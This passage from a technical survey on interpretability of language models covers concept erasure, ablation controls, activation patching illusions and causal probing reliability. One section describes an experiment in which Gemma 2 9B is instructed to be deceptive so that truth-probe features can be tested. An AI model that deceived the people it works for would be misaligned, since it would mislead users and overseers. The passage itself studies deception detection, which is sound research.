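| French woman | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| French man | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
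| English woman | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| English man | (−3, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |

Ablation and LEACE both make women and men identical, but ablation also deletes the information about language in the first coordinate. The average squared change is 5 for ablation and 1 for LEACE.

Ablating an ordinary probe direction erases much less. After Zhao did this in five models, new ridge probes still reached an R² of 0.26–0.50.

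Despite this guarantee, later layers may be able to recover a concept that no linear probe can find, because those layers are not linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that the AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when both groups have the same mean. Suppose four women score 1, a fifth scores −4, and all men score 0. Both means are 0, but a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man 80% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.8.

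Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with gentler methods. Mean projection removes the difference between each class's mean and the mean of all other texts. The table gives the share of words BERT predicted correctly after each intervention and, in brackets, the share after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was again 94%.

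| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
| Mean projection | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

With INLP, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases. With the other methods, targeted removal had a clear effect, while random removal had almost none. BERT therefore uses these properties, but much less than the original drops in performance suggested.

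LEACE can also erase a concept at every layer. Erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, higher than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its overall frequency. Losing part of speech alone shouldn't make a model do worse than a method that ignores context, so the erasure must have disrupted other computations too.

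### Controls for interventions

Almost any large enough change to an embedding affects the output, so steering and ablation experiments both need controls. The basic control for steering is to add a random vector of the same length. For ablation, removing one random direction is too weak a control, because in 4,096 dimensions the removed component is typically only about 1.6% as long as the embedding. A fairer control changes the embedding by as much as the real ablation does.

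The second control is to measure concepts that should stay the same, as Park and colleagues did when they steered from "king" to "queen" and checked capitalization. Elazar and colleagues tested whether removing a concept had destroyed other information by giving the removed labels back to BERT and training a new output layer. Accuracy rose from 62% to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too. This test can miss some unrelated damage because the extra training can make up for it.

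The output also has to remain coherent. If a model produces gibberish instead of answering "True" or "False", we learn little about the concept from a change in the relative probabilities of the two words.

### Features of a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues asked whether the features a probe weights most heavily are the ones that affect the model's answers. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to be deceptive and had it label factual statements true or false. The features came from a sparse autoencoder at layer 20. Each has a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ that measures how strongly the feature is present in an embedding.

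They ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used |w·dᵢ|, the alignment of a feature with the probe direction w. The second used gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in fᵢ would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap was 11–14% for lists of 16 to 200 features, but the correlation between the full rankings was only 0.10.

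Ablating features means subtracting their contributions fᵢdᵢ from the embedding. Features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers when Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 of them, and 27% when they ablated 54. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features 1%. The model continued to answer "True" or "False" every time. A further comparison used 16 features per set and averaged over five runs:

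| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as ablating the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. The first row suggests that much of the problem comes from ignoring activations. A feature can be closely aligned with the probe but inactive in most texts, where ablating it does nothing.

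The paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, is broader than this result. Ablating the whole probe direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the model seems to use the direction. The experiment covered one layer of one model, and it shows only that the probe's alignment with individual features doesn't reliably predict which of them affect the answers. The difference between features high in both rankings and probe-only features was also smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. The first group then flipped 12.2% of answers and the second flipped 8.5%.

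It is also uncertain whether the features represent truth. Across 800 statements, ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so it switched 12% of its "True" answers and 4% of its "False" ones. Its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Ablation could produce the same pattern if the features only made the model more likely to say "True".

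### Backups and dormant pathways

An ablation can miss a direction that the model uses. Suppose two coordinates are both 1 for women and −1 for men, and the model writes "she" if their sum is positive. Ablating either coordinate alone changes no answers, although the model uses both. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance doesn't show that information is unused. LEACE would erase both coordinates, since the mean of each differs between women and men. But it wouldn't affect a copy in another token's embedding, and later layers could restore the information from that copy.

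Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible. Probes on later layers lost only 6–13 percentage points of accuracy. Later layers can probably work out the part of speech again from the word's identity and context.

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *activation patching*, a researcher copies part of an embedding from one text into another. Patching along u from text A into text B gives

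$$h_B'=h_B+(h_A\cdot u-h_B\cdot u)\,u .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. For example, let the first two coordinates be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let the third be 0 for every real text. The model's preference for "she" over "he" is x₁ + 2x₃, so it ignores x₂. Now take u = (0, 1, 1)/√2:

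| Embedding | Value | Preference for "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Man | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Man, patched along u from the woman | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Woman, u ablated | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| Woman, x₂ and x₃ both set to zero | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The model gets gender entirely from x₁, as the last row shows, even though the direction u detects gender perfectly, patching along it reverses the man's result, and ablating it removes the woman's preference. These results occur because u combines x₂, which differs between women and men but has no effect, with x₃, which has an effect but is normally inactive. Patching along x₂ and x₃ separately would reveal the illusion, because neither patch would change the result.

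Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in a task that requires tracking the order of names in a sentence. They searched for the direction whose patch changed the answer most, and found it in the hidden part of a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. The hidden part typically has about four times as many numbers as the layer's output. At least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions then have no effect on the output, so there are many directions like x₂. Makelov and colleagues argue that the embeddings passed from layer to layer are less prone to this illusion.

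The algebra doesn't rule out that the model uses both (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) and that their effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because such pairs should exist in almost every layer between two parts of the model that communicate about a feature.

### Incomplete and unselective interventions

An intervention may also fail to change the concept fully, or may change other concepts as well. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems with separate probes trained on different data. They used sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden, and altered whether BERT's embedding represented the subject as singular or plural. Both of their scores have the form

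$$1-\frac{\delta}{\delta_{\max}} ,$$

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and δ_max is its largest possible value. For *completeness*, δ compares the probe's probabilities for the altered concept with the intended ones. After a perfect removal, singular and plural should both get 50%. If the probe gives 80% and 20% instead, δ is 0.3, the maximum is 0.5, and completeness is 0.4. For *selectivity*, δ compares the probabilities for another concept before and after the intervention, in this case whether the noun just before the verb is singular or plural. This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for control tasks.

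| Intervention at the final layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subject's number with INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Removing it with RLACE, a related method | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Switching singular and plural with INLP's classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Switching them with three nonlinear methods | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |

Switching the value worked much better than removing it, even with the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores for removal may be partly an artefact. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the separate probes were never trained on embeddings without number, and their outputs for them may be arbitrary. In the first nine layers, the nonlinear methods were the most reliable, but no method was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama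 3 8B and Pythia 70M. It reports that a new method has perfect completeness and higher overall reliability than three older methods in almost every test.

### What the outcomes establish

The conclusions below assume that random changes of the same size have little effect, other concepts stay the same and the output remains coherent. They apply only to the layer, texts and output tested.

| Ablation changes the output as predicted | Steering does too | Conclusion |
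|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Good evidence that the model uses the direction, unless the change goes through a dormant pathway |
| Yes | No | The model needs something along the direction, but other conditions must also hold, or the steering was too weak |
| No | Yes | Later layers can respond to the direction, but there is no evidence that the model relies on it for these texts |
| No | No | There is no evidence of use, but the model may have a backup copy or use a direction that the probe missed |
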